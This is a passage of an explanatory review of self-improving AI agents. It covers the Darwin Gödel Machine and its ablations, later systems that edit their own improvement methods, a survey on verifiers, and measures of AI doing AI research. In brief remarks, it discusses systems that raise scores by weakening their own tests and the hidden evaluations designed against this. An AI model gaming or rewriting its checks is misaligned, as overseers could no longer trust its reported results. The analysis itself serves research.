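1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours good agents and the second favours neglected ones.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight |
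|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 50% | 9 | 0.050 |
| Slightly worse, not yet tried as a parent | 40% | 0 | 0.269 |
| Much worse, not yet tried as a parent | 20% | 0 | 0.047 |

The slightly worse agent is over five times as likely to be the next parent as the best one.

The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. One useful change let the agent edit part of a file instead of rewriting all of it. Another had it make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

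Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed. The Polyglot column below shows results on the 50-task sample they used to compare the versions.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
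| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The full system raised its SWE-bench score by 30 points. When the first agent made every change, so that the improvement operator could not get better, the score still rose by 19 points. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore needed no recursion, and the other 11 points are the evidence that better agents were also better at making improvements.

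Removing the archive did more damage. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. With an archive, the system can continue from such an agent or go back to an earlier one. Otherwise, one bad change makes all the later ones harder, because the system can't go back.

The share of new agents that could still edit code is a more direct measure of skill at self-modification. It was 51.3 per cent in the full system and 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every change. It was also 32.5 per cent in the version without the archive, where agents did modify themselves. Self-modification seems to have helped only when the system could choose which agents would do it.

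These gains may be smaller than they appear. The full run cost more than twice as much as the run without self-modification or the run without the archive, each of which cost about $10,000. The best agent's score is also partly luck, because the system chose it from dozens of agents by their scores on the same tasks. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38 per cent of the sample but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14 per cent on both. o1 could also see SWE-bench's private tests when it suggested improvements, though Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents' changes by hand and found no answers written into the code.

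Some of the improvements carried over to other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the first agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the best agent scored 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, the two agents scored 35.6 and 36.8 per cent with the same replacement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot results give little support for that claim.

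Before the project, people had built an open-source agent that scored 51 per cent on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore roughly matched good human engineering but did not surpass it. It also could not change its language model, the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, or the tests.

### Systems that edit their own method of improvement

Later systems have worked on these fixed parts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changed how parents are chosen. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's developers found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further improvement, so they judge an agent by the performance of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of the tasks and its descendants about 45 per cent, while agent B solves 40 per cent and its descendants about 55 per cent. If both had the same number of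 children, the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B because its descendants perform better.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) observes that most earlier work improved the archive and the choice of parents but neglected the editing step, in which an agent typically sees one record of one failure. The Mendel machine instead gives the agent comparisons across tasks and family lines, to help it separate changes that matter from accidents. The paper reports consistent gains on SWE-bench and Polyglot.

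Successors' scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026) cites 56.7 per cent for the Huxley machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 78.3 per cent for a later system by Liu and colleagues. But the systems use different language models, so the higher score may not reflect a better method of self-improvement.

*Hyperagents* (2026) goes further than the others in making the improvement operator editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that writes changes to the program and can also rewrite itself. For example, the meta agent might add a rule to check which earlier changes failed before it proposes another, and later versions could replace that rule with a better one. The system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and extends the approach beyond coding. That extension needs an editable meta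 agent because getting better at a task like judging essays would not make a program better at editing code.

A system that can edit its method of improvement may not make that method better. Researchers could test whether it does by giving the original meta agent and an evolved one the same starting program and budget, on a kind of task new to both, and comparing how much each improves the program. Repeating the test with meta agents from successive rounds would also show whether the gains compound or level off.

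The verifier is harder to hand over to the system, because a system that can change its own test can raise its score by making the test easier. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes one compromise, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent evolves together with the coding agent. The reviewer gives early feedback on each task, but the full Polyglot test still follows. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions a stricter system, AIDE², which accepts a change to itself only after an evaluation it cannot see.

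| System | What the loop changes | What guides the search | What changes in the improvement operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a user's problem | Gemini, earlier programs and the user's scoring function | Some of the prompts |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The software around a coding agent's model | Records of failures and coding tests | The agent that makes the edits |
| Hyperagents | A task agent and a meta agent | The archive and test scores | The whole procedure for writing changes |
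| Red Queen Gödel Machine | A coding agent and its reviewer | The reviewer and coding tests | The agent that makes the edits and part of the verifier |

In the July 2026 paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve, and that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. Self-modification added 11 points to the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench score, which is some evidence against the first claim. But this result shows only that an evolved improver did better than the original over 80 rounds, which could happen even if each gain was smaller than the last.

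### A survey of 1,250 papers

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside test, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the test or the improvement mechanism. Nearly all the papers study bounded self-refinement.

They also rank verifiers from most to least reliable:

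1. **Formal verifiers**, such as proof checkers, accept only correct work.
2. **Running the program** on tests is reliable but incomplete, since a faulty program can pass.
3. **Learned judges**, such as a language model that grades answers, are only as good as their own judgement.
4. **Internal signals**, such as a model's confidence in its own answer, are the easiest to fool.

Chen and colleagues find that systems with more reliable verifiers have improved themselves more. AlphaEvolve and FunSearch use the two most reliable kinds of verifier. As an example of weak verification, the survey cites an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. Without outside feedback, the amount of change between revisions fell by 55 per cent. A single outside check in the third round increased it again.

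A calculation shows why the verifier matters so much. Suppose a verifier accepts every helpful change but also some unhelpful ones. The table gives the percentage of accepted changes that help.

| Unhelpful changes that pass | If 1 proposal in 20 helps | If 1 proposal in 200 helps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 84 | 33 |
| 20% | 21 | 2.5 |

As good changes become rarer, a verifier that used to be adequate starts to accept mostly mistakes. A system that has already made the easy improvements therefore needs both a better verifier and better ideas to keep improving.

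Chen and colleagues describe the link between verifiers and improvement as a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". Part of the pattern may arise because improvement is easier to demonstrate in proofs or code than in essays. Published improvements would then cluster around strong verifiers even if systems improved equally everywhere. The experiment with the outside check is better evidence for the link because it changed the feedback and kept the task the same.

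The classification is also approximate. Chen and colleagues sorted papers by theme and keyword rules, and a single annotator made the corrections. They estimate that about 54 of the 379 papers they added in a second search were off topic. Errors on that scale would not overturn a finding about nearly all the papers. A bigger limitation is that the survey covers only public papers, and the companies doing the most advanced work publish only part of it.

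### AI systems doing AI research

Companies have started to publish measures of this work, almost all of them self-reported. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems. The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress, since the important idea may be in a few lines among thousands of routine ones.

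In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, which estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible. Even if Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 per cent would take as long as before. In practice, Claude's share also takes time, and people have to supervise it.

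In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In Yudkowsky's analogy of a nuclear pile, the multiplication factor would still be below 1. That conclusion may not hold for long if the share of work that AI leads keeps rising as it did between February and August.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), a more independent check, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote their own papers, but the original authors rejected both. A repeat of one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. The agents failed at the part of research that a test suite can't check, though two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge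 someone else's answer to their own question too harshly.

### Choosing problems and judging results

Dreyfus, Deutsch, and Jaeger and colleagues argued in different ways that deciding what matters, or coming up with a new explanation, takes more than running a search. The systems built so far leave much of that work to people. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies AlphaEvolve's scoring function. Writing that function can be most of the difficulty. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards it needed to reach valid solutions. For instance, a mathematician who asks for points as far apart as possible may learn from the first absurd answer that the points must also stay inside a square.

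Chen and colleagues divide choosing a research direction into two abilities. The first is judging whether a proposed project is sound. This can be tested, and the survey cites a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals scored by human reviewers. Twelve leading language models were too optimistic about the proposals. But models can train on scored examples like these, so this looks like a skill that current models lack and could learn. AI systems have recently acquired other missing skills within months, as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

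Systems may also be able to learn to judge results, but this requires a verifier that checks the reasoning as well as the answer. Chen and colleagues describe agents that rediscovered laws in simulated physics. Some reached the right answer while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted. A verifier that checked only the final answer would have accepted this work, and a successor trained on it could have learned to reason the same way.

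The second ability in their division is thinking of questions worth asking and noticing when an old one has stopped being worth the effort. Chen and colleagues point out that a loop with a perfect verifier could become excellent at answering a question that is no longer worth asking. The systems described here give little evidence about whether a machine can avoid this, because their designers chose the goals in advance. The argument from Jaeger and colleagues is therefore mostly untested.

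People learn to choose research problems partly from experience, but it can take years to find out whether a line of research was worth starting. If it took five years, a system that learned only from its own choices would get two rounds of feedback in a decade. It could learn faster from the history of science, which records many choices and their results, but contains much less about the questions nobody pursued.
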